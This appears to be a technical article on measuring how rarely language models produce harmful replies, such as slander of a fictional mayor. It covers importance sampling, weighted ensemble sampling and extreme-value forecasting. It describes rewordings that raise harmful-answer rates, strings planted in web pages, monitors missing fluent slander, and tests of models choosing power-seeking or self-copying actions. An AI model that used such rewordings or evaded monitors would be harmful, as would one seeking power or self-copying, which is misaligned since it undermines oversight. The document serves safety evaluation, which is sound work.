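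The replies that plain sampling eventually found also differed from those that mixing had produced, and the mixed distribution did not make them any more likely than other plain replies. Mixing had made some harmful replies common but missed others that the unaltered model writes. The amount by which mixing raised the ratings also didn't indicate how rare such replies were in plain sampling. On Qwen3.5-4B, mixing raised the ratings for political bias and self-harm encouragement by similar amounts, 48 and 44 points, but plain sampling needed 63 samples to match the first and 898 to match the second.

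So if mixing produces fluent slander of Varnholt with a high average token probability, the tester can say that its wording is typical of the model. But the tester needs evidence from the unaltered model to say that it slanders her in ordinary use, even once a year.

### What the examples are good for

A developer can use such a reply without knowing how often it would occur, first to diagnose what went wrong. The transcript may show a mistake that a probability alone would not, such as the model confusing Varnholt with another mayor or treating a question about her budget as a hint of scandal. The developer can then look for the same mistake in unaltered replies to similar questions. Amplification compares the model before and after a particular stage of training, so it can also help trace the cause to that stage.

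The second use of elicited examples, suggested by Skapars and Manino, is to train a behaviour out of a model. Collecting 1,000 slanders at one per million replies would take about a billion replies, whereas an altered model might produce them in an afternoon. But if the altered model's slanders are mostly crude insults, training against them may have no effect on polite false accusations. The developer should keep some naturally occurring failures, if there are any, out of the training data and check whether failures like them also became rarer.

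The examples can also test a monitor, a program that checks a chatbot's replies before users see them. Running a monitor only on harmless answers about Varnholt doesn't establish that it can catch a harmful one. Typical wording helps here, because a monitor may catch garbled abuse only because it is garbled. If the monitor misses 30 of 100 fluent slanders, the developer has found a weakness worth fixing, however often the chatbot produces slander in normal use. The monitor could still catch a higher or lower share of natural failures, since those may take other forms.

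Gupta and colleagues similarly recommend using two of Anthropic's tools for different purposes. Petri explores a model's behaviour broadly and can use prefills and rewind conversations to find problems. Bloom then measures how common a known problem is across many scenarios, so it lets the tested model write its replies without such steering.

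## Estimating how often one prompt gives the toxic reply

Steering, mixing and amplification can make a model slander Varnholt, but they leave open how often the unaltered model would do so. For a single prompt, the answer is its elicitation probability, which is a sum over every possible reply $y$ to prompt $x$:

$$p(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, h(x, y)$$

Here $h(x, y)$ is 1 if the judge counts the reply as toxic and 0 otherwise. The probability of a toxic reply depends on the model version, the exact wording of the prompt, the decoding settings and the judge, so a tester should report all four with it. It is always 0 or 1 under greedy decoding but can be anything in between under random sampling. The sum has too many terms to compute directly, since GPT-2's vocabulary allows about $10^{47}$ replies of ten tokens. The tester therefore has to estimate the probability from samples.

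### Counting toxic replies in plain samples

The simplest estimate is to send the prompt $n$ times and divide the number of toxic replies by $n$. For a rare behaviour the count will often be zero, which does not mean that the rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean replies in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test has not ruled out at 95% confidence:

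$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 500 clean replies, the upper limit on the toxic reply rate is about 0.6%. If 2,000 people a day send that question about Varnholt, that rate would mean 12 slanderous replies a day, so the test has ruled out very little. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean replies, and lowering it to one in a million takes three million. These limits hold only if the judge misses nothing. If it catches only half of the toxic replies, the limit for 500 replies with none flagged rises to about 1.2%.

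Even a few toxic replies give only a rough estimate of the rate. One toxic reply in 10,000 samples is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. For a relative standard error of 10%, the tester needs about 100 toxic replies. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate that this precision requires about $10^{11}$ samples for a one-in-a-billion behaviour.

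Repeated sampling by Angell and colleagues shows that a small sample can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. With one greedy reply per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them and Qwen to 63.9%. Llama looked safer than Qwen in small samples but less safe after 1,000 samples per request.

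These percentages are shares of requests, so they are little help in estimating the elicitation probability of any one request. A request counts after a single harmful reply, whether its elicitation probability is one in 10,000 or one in ten. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* includes the same warning about its test with 100 replies per request, in which the share was 50%, 80% or 100% depending on the judge. A share of 50% could mean that every request has an elicitation probability of about 0.7%, or that half the requests always succeed and the other half never do.

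Angell and colleagues' requests were also for harmful help. A few concerned the treatment of other people, such as how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, but advice on belittling people is different from text that belittles them. Attempts to elicit slander may well succeed on rare occasions too, since the same kind of training suppresses both slander and harmful help. This is an inference, so a tester who cares about Varnholt has to measure how often those attempts succeed.

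### Reweighting samples from an altered model

Importance sampling gets more hits by drawing replies from an altered model, such as a steered one, and then corrects for the alteration. Let $q(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the altered model gives to reply $y$. Multiplying and dividing each term of the sum by $q(y \mid x)$ changes nothing:

$$p(x) = \sum_y q(y \mid x)\, \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\, h(x, y)$$

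The right-hand side is now an average over replies from the altered model, in which each toxic reply counts not as 1 but as its weight, $w(y) = p(y \mid x)/q(y \mid x)$. With $N$ samples $y_1, \dots, y_N$ from the altered model, the estimate is

$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w(y_i)\, h(x, y_i)$$

A reply's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so its weight is the product of the ratios for each token. Suppose the unaltered model opens an accusation against Varnholt with probability 0.0001, steering raises this to 0.4, and the two models agree on every other token. Each accusation then has a weight of 0.0001/0.4, or 0.00025. The tester draws 500 replies from the steered model, and 200 of them are toxic. The estimate is

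$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{200 \times 0.00025}{500} = 0.0001$$

or one in 10,000. The 300 harmless replies add nothing to the sum but still count towards the 500. Plain sampling would need about 30,000 replies to expect even three hits. In this ideal case, the standard error is only about 5% of the estimate, a precision for which plain sampling would need more than three million replies.

To calculate the weights, the tester needs the probability of every token under both models, after applying any temperature setting or cutoff. If the chatbot's cutoff excludes the first token of the accusation, that token has zero probability in ordinary operation, so the weight is also zero, however often the steered model writes the accusation.

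The example is ideal because all 200 toxic replies have the same weight. A mean weight of 0.00025 could also come from one reply with a weight of 0.05 and 199 with weights close to zero. The whole estimate would then rest on one reply, and a second test that happened not to draw it would put the rate near zero. A common check is the effective sample size, calculated over the toxic replies:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

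It is 200 when the weights are equal and about 1 when a single reply dominates.

### How many samples this saves

Stronger steering produces more toxic replies but makes the weights less equal, so the tester has to balance the two. Angell and colleagues varied the strength of the steering, the share of the unaltered model blended in and the number of tokens steered. They used a tenth of their requests to choose the combination that should give the most stable estimates, then used the same combination for every request.

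Angell and colleagues used this method to match estimates from 10,000 plain samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They describe 500 samples as enough for probabilities of around one in 10,000. The evidence is better for more common behaviours, because at one in 10,000 the plain samples used as a reference would contain only one toxic reply on average, and they acknowledge that the reference is unreliable at that level. They also excluded from the comparison every request for which the reference estimate was zero.

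Angell and colleagues ran a second test on questions that did not ask for anything harmful, which is closer to a pupil asking about Varnholt. One question asked about the mating habits of an octopus that does not exist, to estimate how often the model would invent an answer. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer of the two behaviours they tested. However, they chose leading questions, because typical harmless prompts produce such behaviour too rarely for plain sampling to supply a reference.

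Yang and colleagues tested their version of importance sampling on much rarer events. They trained a copy of the model to make the event more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original, and drew the samples from the copy. Most of the events they tested were appearances of a particular word, because they could calculate those probabilities precisely from the model's token probabilities. On GPT-2, for words with a probability between one in a billion and one in ten million, 128 samples typically gave an estimate within a factor of about 15 of the true value in 95% of repeats. For words with a probability between one in 100 million and one in ten million, the method needed over 800 times less computing than plain sampling, even counting the training.

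The method saved less computing when the event was more complicated. For three given words in any order, the saving was at most about elevenfold, and for the most common combination the method used about 146 times as much computing as plain sampling. A slander is more like the combination than the single word, since the model has to name Varnholt, name a crime and assert that she committed it. A tester who expects a rate of one in 200 would do better to take more plain samples.

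### When the altered model misses a kind of slander

Importance sampling can fail badly without any sign of trouble. Suppose the true rate at which the unaltered model slanders Varnholt is ten in 10,000 replies. One of those ten is crude abuse, and the other nine politely state that she moved hospital funds into a private account. The steered model writes crude abuse in 40% of its replies but makes the polite accusation in only one in 100,000.

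A test with 500 samples from the steered model has a 99.5% chance of containing no polite accusation. In that case, the tester estimates the rate from the crude abuse alone and gets about one in 10,000, a tenth of the true rate. The effective sample size is about 200, which looks excellent. In the other 0.5% of tests, a polite accusation appears, and its weight of 90 raises the estimate to about 18%. The method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average to the right answer over endless repeats, but nearly everyone who runs the test once will report a figure ten times too low.

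Yang and colleagues call this under-coverage, and they stress that weights from the replies a tester has seen cannot reveal the replies that are missing. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, prove how bad it can get. If a share $\rho$ of the model's toxic replies is of a kind that the altered model writes with probability $\eta$, then

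$$\frac{\text{Var}(\hat{p})}{p^2} \ge \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{\rho^2}{\eta} - 1\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is 0.9, $\eta$ is 0.00001 and $N$ is 500, so the standard deviation of the estimate is at least 13 times the true rate. Blending in some of the unaltered model's token probabilities, as Angell and colleagues do, keeps $\eta$ above zero, but $\eta$ may still be tiny.

Importance sampling is more reliable for setting a lower bound on the true rate than an upper bound. The weights are never negative and the estimate is correct on average, so by Markov's inequality the estimate can be 20 or more times the true rate in at most 5% of tests. An estimate of one in 10,000 therefore supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that the rate is at least one in 200,000, provided the tester fixed the altered model before drawing the samples. No similar argument limits how far the estimate can fall below the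 true rate, so a tester who needs an upper bound has to use samples from the unaltered model.

As a precaution, the tester can build one steering vector from crude insults and another from polite accusations, and treat a large difference between the two estimates as a warning. If plain sampling produces any toxic replies, the tester can also check their probability under the altered model. If that probability is lower than under the unaltered model, the alteration does not capture how the original model actually fails.

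### Sampling without an altered model

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues applied weighted ensemble sampling to language models. Physicists had developed the method to simulate rare molecular events. The unaltered model writes every token, but the tester pauses the replies partway through and devotes more sampling to those that seem more likely to become toxic.

Suppose the tester starts 1,000 replies to a question about Varnholt, each with a weight of 0.001. After a few tokens, 990 are describing her record in office and 10 have begun to hint at a scandal. The tester sorts them into two groups and gives each group 500 places. In the scandal group the tester copies the 10 partial replies until there are 500, and in the other group a random draw keeps about half. Each group keeps its total weight and divides it equally among its members, so every copy in the scandal group now has a weight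 of 0.01/500, or 0.00002. The model then continues all 1,000 replies, each copy going its own way. If five copies end in a false accusation and no other reply does, the estimate is

$$5 \times 0.00002 = 0.0001$$

In practice, the tester regroups the replies several times. The estimate is unbiased however the tester forms the groups, but poor groups waste the effort. When Liu and colleagues grouped replies at random in one experiment, 91% of the runs found no toxic text. They got their best results by grouping replies first by the model's internal activations, which can carry early signs of how a reply will turn out, and later by the judge's score.

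One test of the method used a very small model that writes children's stories and a toxicity classifier to judge its outputs. On one story opening, the classifier counted about one continuation in 80,000 as toxic. The better groupings needed about half as many samples as plain sampling for the same accuracy, while grouping by the classifier's score alone needed more than twice as many. On another opening, the best grouping was 57 times as efficient as plain sampling. However, the classifier's judgments were odd, and one of the stories it counted as toxic was about two friends making mud pies.

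Liu and colleagues also report that their method was more accurate than Angell and colleagues' on the first opening. For the best groupings, its average estimates differed from the reference by 1% to 4%, compared with 35% for Angell and colleagues' method. But the reference is based on only 13 toxic stories in about a million plain samples, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.7 to 2.1 per 100,000, which includes the averages of both methods. Estimates from single runs also had a standard deviation larger than the rate itself.

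On larger models, the comparison used requests for harmful help. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to one request in the hate and harassment category 3.8% of the time. With 1,024 samples, weighted ensemble sampling gave an average estimate of 3.2%, and Angell and colleagues' method gave 2.1%. Plain sampling would have worked well here, since 1,024 samples would contain about 39 harmful replies. For a different request to Qwen2.5-7B, with a rate of 0.38%, the two methods' estimates were 0.28% and 0.10% respectively. The comparison put Angell and colleagues' steered model at a disadvantage, because Liu and colleagues used 768 of its 1,024 samples to tune it for a single request, whereas Angell and colleagues tuned once for a whole set.

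The two methods suit different kinds of rare reply. Weighted ensemble sampling works well when a reply drifts towards slander in stages, because the tester can copy the partial replies that have started to drift. If everything depends on one token with a probability of 0.0001, and no earlier token makes it more likely, probably none of 1,000 partial replies will contain it, and the tester will have nothing to copy. Steering can raise the probability of that token directly. A tester without access to the model's internals cannot steer it, but can still use the weaker version of weighted ensemble sampling that groups partial replies by the judge's score, as long as the service lets them continue a partial reply.

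### Changing the criterion after the test

Weighted ensemble sampling has a clearer advantage when the definition of a toxic reply changes after the test. Suppose the tester looked only for crude abuse of Varnholt and then decides that polite false accusations also count. The stored replies and weights from weighted ensemble sampling still give an unbiased estimate for the wider definition, because the unaltered model wrote all the replies. A model steered towards crude abuse may have produced hardly any polite accusations, so an estimate from reweighting its old samples would suffer from under-coverage.

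Liu and colleagues tested this by lowering the score at which a story counts as toxic, without generating any new text. The table gives average estimates per 100,000 stories for the opening described above.

| Score needed to count as toxic | Plain-sampling reference | Weighted ensemble sampling | Angell and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (original) | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
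| 1 | 23.4 | 23.3 | 2.8 |

The last row is the most reliable because its reference is based on about 245 stories. Under the widest criterion, reusing samples from the steered model gave an estimate of about an eighth of the true rate. Testers who use importance sampling should therefore settle the written criterion first, and build a new altered model if they later widen it.

### The same question in other words

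Even an accurate elicitation probability applies only to one exact wording. Angell and colleagues had the model Grok-3 reword 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning and adding no tricks, and estimated the rate for every version. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated rate was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. For the request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the corresponding rates were about one in seven million and one in 700.

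The exact size of these jumps is doubtful. The highest of 25 uncertain estimates tends to be too high, and a very low estimate may mean that the steered model missed the ways the unaltered model fails. Some rewordings also shifted the meaning slightly. But plain sampling confirmed that the effect is large. Angell and colleagues sampled 100 replies from the unaltered models for each of 100 requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of the worst rewordings. For Phi-4, the share rose from 5% to 31%.

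"Who is Ilse Varnholt?" might draw the accusation once in ten million replies, and "What is Mayor Varnholt known for?" once in a thousand. A tester with a fixed number of samples will therefore usually learn more by sampling 25 wordings a few hundred times each than by sampling one wording 10,000 times. Most wordings will still have no hits, and the tester must choose which to sample further. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) examines whether the first few results, and what the prompts have in common, are enough to rank the prompts without estimating each one's rate.

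## Projecting from a test set to millions of queries

A tester who has estimated the elicitation probability of 1,000 questions about Varnholt has to estimate how likely untested questions are to draw the accusation before predicting what will happen when people ask a million. The riskiest of the 1,000 may draw it once in 10,000 replies, while a question that nobody tested draws it half the time.

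### A few prompts can carry most of the risk

Suppose that ten of the million questions each have a 10% chance of eliciting the accusation, and the other 999,990 each have a one-in-a-billion chance. Asking all million questions will produce the accusation against Varnholt about once on average, almost entirely because of those ten. A random sample of 1,000 questions has about a 1% chance of including any of them. If it includes none, the average elicitation probability in the sample will be about a thousand times too low.

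Failures cluster this way in at least one field. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the names and numbers in school maths problems to make about 100,000 versions of each, and recorded which ones three small models got wrong. In three examples, a single value of one variable appeared in 81% to 86% of the errors. One model went wrong mostly when the problem contained the fraction 2/7. Kim and colleagues took a majority vote over several answers to each problem, which removes random slips and strengthens the clustering. Toxic replies may cluster differently, but Angell and colleagues' rewordings, which raised the chance of a toxic reply to one request from one in eight million to 28%, suggest that they cluster too.

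### Three measures of the risk

In their 2025 forecasting work, Jones and colleagues define three measures of risk for $n$ queries $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from a distribution $D$. For example, five questions about Varnholt might have elicitation probabilities of 0.2, 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.0001.

Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the queries, here 0.2:

$$\max_{i \le n}\ p(x_i)$$

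Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[p(x) > \tau\big]$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, one of the five questions counts, so the frequency in this small set is 20%.

Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one toxic reply if the model answers each query once:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} \big(1 - p(x_i)\big)$$

For the five questions this is $1 - 0.8 \times 0.99 \times 0.999 \times 0.9999 \times 0.9999$, or about 21%.

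The measures can disagree. In the earlier example of a million harmless questions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of drawing the accusation, no question passes the threshold and the worst-query risk is tiny, but the aggregate risk is 63%. Jones and colleagues also found high aggregate risk in cases where no single query was very risky. For a busy chatbot, aggregate risk soon approaches 100%, whether the expected number of slanders is five or five thousand. That expected number, the sum of the elicitation probabilities, is then more useful.

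### Fitting a line to the ten highest scores

Jones and colleagues forecast all three measures from one quantity, $Q(n)$, the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[p(x) \ge Q(n)\big] = \frac{1}{n}$$

A test of 1,000 questions gives a rough direct estimate of $Q(1{,}000)$. For larger $n$ the tester has to extrapolate.

The tester first converts each elicitation probability into a score,

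$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

which rises with $p$. A probability of one in a million becomes −2.63, one in 10,000 becomes −2.22, and one in ten becomes −0.83. The tester then takes the ten highest scores and notes what share of the test queries scored at least as high, from about 1 in 1,000 for the top score to 10 in 1,000 for the tenth. Next comes a straight line, fitted by least squares:

$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

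Here $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$, and $a$ is negative because higher scores are rarer. Setting the share to $1/n$ gives the score that one query in $n$ should reach, and reversing the conversion gives the probability:

$$Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad Q(n) = \exp\big(-\exp(-Q_\psi(n))\big)$$

The line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $-\log_{10} p$ by the same factor. Suppose one question in 100 about Varnholt has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. Then $-\log_{10} p$ has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and the forecast is that it will fall by a third again with each further tenfold increase.

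| Number of questions | Size of the exponent | Forecast highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

So if no test question draws the accusation more than once in 10,000 replies, a tester would forecast that the riskiest of a million questions draws it about once in 15 replies.

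The same table gives behaviour frequencies, meaning the share of questions whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold. For a threshold of 1.7%, that share is about one question in 100,000. To estimate aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate a large set of queries, taking the common elicitation probabilities from the test results and the rarest from the fitted line.

### Why extreme value theory suggests a line

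Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. One of its main theorems covers the highest of many independent draws. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of that maximum approaches one of three shapes, whatever distribution the draws came from. One of the three is the Gumbel distribution, for which the chance that the highest of $N$ scores is at most $\psi$ is

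$$\exp\big(-e^{-(\psi - \mu)/\beta}\big)$$

where $\mu$ and $\beta$ set its position and width. That chance is also $(1 - S(\psi))^N$, since all $N$ scores must be at most $\psi$, and for small $S$ this is close to $\exp(-N S(\psi))$. Equating the two and taking logarithms gives

$$\log S(\psi) \approx -\frac{\psi - \mu}{\beta} - \log N$$

which is a straight line in $\psi$.

The theorem doesn't determine which of the three shapes applies. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel by analogy with training, where a model's error falls predictably as computation increases. Drawing more queries to find a worse one is a little like optimising for longer, so they expect similar regularity. The analogy is a reason to try the line, but it doesn't prove that the Gumbel applies.

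The theorem also does not guarantee that the line is already straight at practical sample sizes. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, note that even scores from a normal distribution, whose maxima do approach the Gumbel shape, have a curved tail. The forecast is too high if high scores become rare faster than the line predicts, and too low if they become rare more slowly.

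### Tests on chemistry, biology and power-seeking

Jones and colleagues did not test their method on toxic text. To test for misuse, they chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics and had a Claude model write 100,000 prompts on each. They mostly measured the probability that the tested model would answer with one particular harmful sentence, because this can be computed exactly from a single run of the model. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the pretrained versions of both. They compared their method, which fits a line to the top ten scores, with a baseline that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

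The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| What they forecast | Line through the top ten | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Aggregate risk, harmful sentence, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Behaviour frequency, key word of that sentence, from 1,000 queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Worst-query risk, power-seeking and similar choices | 0.06 | 0.12 |

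When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, the result was within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of misuse cases. Across all the sizes they tried, the share was 72%. The average error was still 1.7 powers of ten because some forecasts missed by much more. If 72% of the forecasts were wrong by at most one power of ten, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.4 powers of ten on average, a factor of more than 2,000. Many of these errors would make little practical difference, because the probability of a model producing one exact sentence is usually tiny. In absolute terms, the average errors were all below two percentage points.

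The line underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, against 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model. However, the line's lower rate is partly a by-product of the method. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the standard way of assigning shares to the ten ranked scores raises the forecast on average.

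The test most like a search for slander used Claude 3.5 Haiku. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 replies to each query, or 500 where harmful replies were rare, and counted those that contained a keyword for the topic. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries had an average log10 error of 0.17, which is a factor of about 1.5. When no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but a later query did, the forecast had predicted this 75% of the time.

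But with 100 replies per question, a slander that occurs once in 10,000 replies will almost always have an estimated probability of zero, which gives no usable score. Angell and colleagues propose using their importance sampling to estimate the forecast's probabilities with fewer samples. The tester can also save samples by stopping early on questions that are clearly not among the ten riskiest.

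The power-seeking tests used 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a chatbot. The model chose between two actions, one of which would gain it power, keep it running or copy it elsewhere. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from its behaviour in open conversation.

The researchers also used the forecasts to plan a search for the single most effective prompt. With a fixed budget, a tester could get many prompts from one generator or fewer from another. The forecast picked the better generator 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the generator that won more often. When the two generators' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

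### A test on toxic prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on toxicity, with worse results. They took 85,601 real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat and measured the probability that each of eleven open models, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, would begin its reply with an offensive word. For every model, forecasts from 44 prompts underestimated the worst-query risk at some deployment sizes. At the least favourable size for each model, the true risk was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast.

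Forty-four prompts is a very small test set, and picking the least favourable size makes the errors look larger. But using a bigger test set did not reliably fix the errors. In a related experiment on one of the smaller models, the forecasts were for deployments ten times the size of the test set. They were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000.

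Forecasts can be too low when the test set happens to lack a rare kind of prompt. Suppose one question in 10,000 about Varnholt comes from readers of a local forum where people joke about the hospital. A test of 900 questions has about a 9% chance of including one, while a deployment of 90,000 will almost certainly include several. If the jokes make the accusation far more likely, a line fitted through the top ten scores from the other questions will not reflect that increase.

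Schwarzer and Niekum try to reduce forecast error by training the tested model until the forecast fits it. Their first attempts on toxic prompts ruined the models, which then answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. A gentler version of the training left the one small model they tried it on almost unchanged and cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2.

### Why forced prompts spoil the forecast

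The method assumes that the test queries and the deployment queries are random draws from the same distribution. A developer can get close to this by sampling past conversations or running a small public trial. Prompts found by searching for high elicitation probabilities break the assumption because they are not random draws.

Suppose the tester adds ten optimised strings, with elicitation probabilities between 50% and 70%, to the 1,000 ordinary questions. The strings now have the ten highest scores, so the line is fitted only to them. It implies that about one question in 100, or 10,000 in every million, produces the accusation at least half the time. The forecast for the riskiest of a million questions rises from 6.5% to roughly 95%, even if no user ever types those strings and ordinary use is no riskier than before.

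Leaving the strings out of the test set can cause the opposite error. If attackers plant the strings in web pages that users paste in, a test on clean questions will miss the danger. Jones and colleagues also warn that attackers adapt to a model over time.

A small change in the query distribution can make a projection unreliable. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard overall measures and still differ by any amount in their highest scores. For example, if two questions in every 100,000 start to quote a smear about Varnholt, overall traffic looks the same, but the riskiest question in 100,000 may be completely different.

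Forced prompts can still support a narrower forecast, about further prompts from the same generator. Jones and colleagues made this kind of forecast for misuse prompts, using a generator that imitated an attacker. A tester can also score 1,000 prompts from a trained generator and forecast the highest score among 100,000, as long as the generator is not trained further. This estimates what a larger search would achieve, but not what the pupil with the school project will read.

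### Weighting inputs from a known distribution

A search can help estimate a rate if the tester knows how likely each prompt is. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) defined eight input distributions by exact rules. One strings together random English words according to their frequency, and another begins with "He screamed" or "She screamed" and continues in random capitals and punctuation. They then asked how often a very small language model, using greedy decoding, would produce a given token next.

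The true rates lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton established them with more than four billion random inputs per distribution, but allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs of the model. Their best methods applied importance sampling to the prompts. With $q(x)$ as the probability that the search picks input $x$, and $h(x)$ equal to 1 if the model then produces the token and 0 otherwise, the rate is

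$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[h(x) = 1] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{D(x)}{q(x)}\, h(x)\right]$$

An optimised string that users almost never type has a tiny $D(x)$, so it adds almost nothing to the estimate, even if it reliably produces toxic output. The line through the top ten scores lacks this correction, but nobody has a formula for $D(x)$ when the prompts come from real people.

Wu and Hilton's other methods don't need an input that produces the rare token. They run the model on ordinary inputs, fit a distribution to its internal activations or token scores, and calculate how often that distribution would produce the token. One method assumes that each set of activations can be split into two parts that vary independently. It recombines parts from different inputs, which turns 65,000 observations into about four billion artificial ones. These methods did worse than importance sampling but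 better than plain sampling, and they could still give an estimate when a search finds no such input.

Both the inputs and the outputs were much simpler than a conversation about a mayor. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer worried about one token could just block it. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a shorter account of the same work, suggests using a text generator as the input distribution. For Varnholt, a language model could write the questions and supply the probability of each one. The estimate would then apply to that model's questions, which may not resemble the public's.

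Kim and colleagues used a simpler known distribution, in which every version of a maths problem was equally likely. Their program learned which values caused errors, sampled those more often and reweighted the results. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling for the same precision.

### Which estimate counts as best

Comparing such methods requires a rule for scoring their errors. If the true rate is $t$ and the estimate is $e$, Wu and Hilton's rule gives a penalty of

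$$\frac{t}{e} - \ln\frac{t}{e} - 1$$

An estimate ten times too high receives a penalty of 1.4, and one ten times too low receives 6.7. An estimate of zero, which is what a search gives when it finds nothing, receives an infinite penalty. Wu and Hilton avoided this problem by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, but someone testing a real chatbot does not know those rates.

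*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a penalty that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates. The penalty is also "proper", meaning that a method gets the lowest expected penalty by reporting its best estimate.

The choice of penalty changed which method won. On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, Parulekar and Liu's method beat the recombination method on two of three models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more, the recombination method won because it tends to estimate too high. A developer deciding whether to release a chatbot may prefer that bias, while one choosing which of 50 suspected problems to fix first may not. Both should choose the penalty before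 comparing the methods.

### The prompt source is part of the result

Even a perfect estimate applies only to the distribution from which the prompts were drawn. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models write extremely long or repetitive replies. The researchers built each prompt by drawing at random from a helper model's vocabulary, then repeated the test with a different helper.

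NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B wrote at least 20,000 tokens in 54.5% of cases when the prompts were built from its own vocabulary, but in only 0.93% when they were built from the vocabulary of a small Qwen model. For Mistral 7B, the same switch raised the rate from 1.9% to 9.0%. Eshra and colleagues conclude that changing the prompt source changes the quantity being measured, so neither source gives a model's true failure rate. They call their results "controlled reference measures" and warn against reading them as rates in deployment.

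Testing every model on prompts from the same source makes the comparison fair. On the small Qwen model's prompts, the share of overlong replies ranged from 0.13% for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. But these prompts were random strings of tokens, and the models could rank differently on questions people really ask.

One tester might find that a model produces slander once in 50,000 questions written by a language model, while another finds a rate of one in 5,000 on questions from readers of Varnholt's local newspaper. Both rates could be right because the questions differ. Anyone projecting to a million queries therefore has to state where the test prompts came from, and the projection covers ordinary use only if those prompts are a fair sample of what ordinary users ask.

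## Finding out whether ordinary users would meet the output

A search may find a question that makes the tested model accuse Varnholt, and repeated sampling can show how often the model responds that way. To work out whether ordinary users would see the accusation, the tester also needs to know how often people ask similar questions.

Suppose a chatbot receives a billion queries a day, 1 in 100,000 of them resembles the question that the tester found, and each of those draws the accusation once in 10,000 replies. The expected number of accusations a day is

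$$10^9 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 1$$

The chatbot would accuse her 100 times a day if such questions made up 1 in 1,000 queries, and about once in 270 years if they made up 1 in ten billion. The elicitation probability is the same in all three cases. A tester who has measured it to within 10%, but can only guess the share of queries to within a factor of 100, knows the daily number of accusations only to within a factor of 100.

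Both numbers have to describe the same set of questions. Hardly anyone will type the exact wording the search found. If the tester counts every question about Varnholt as similar, the elicitation probability has to be an average over all those questions, most of which are probably safer than the one the search found.

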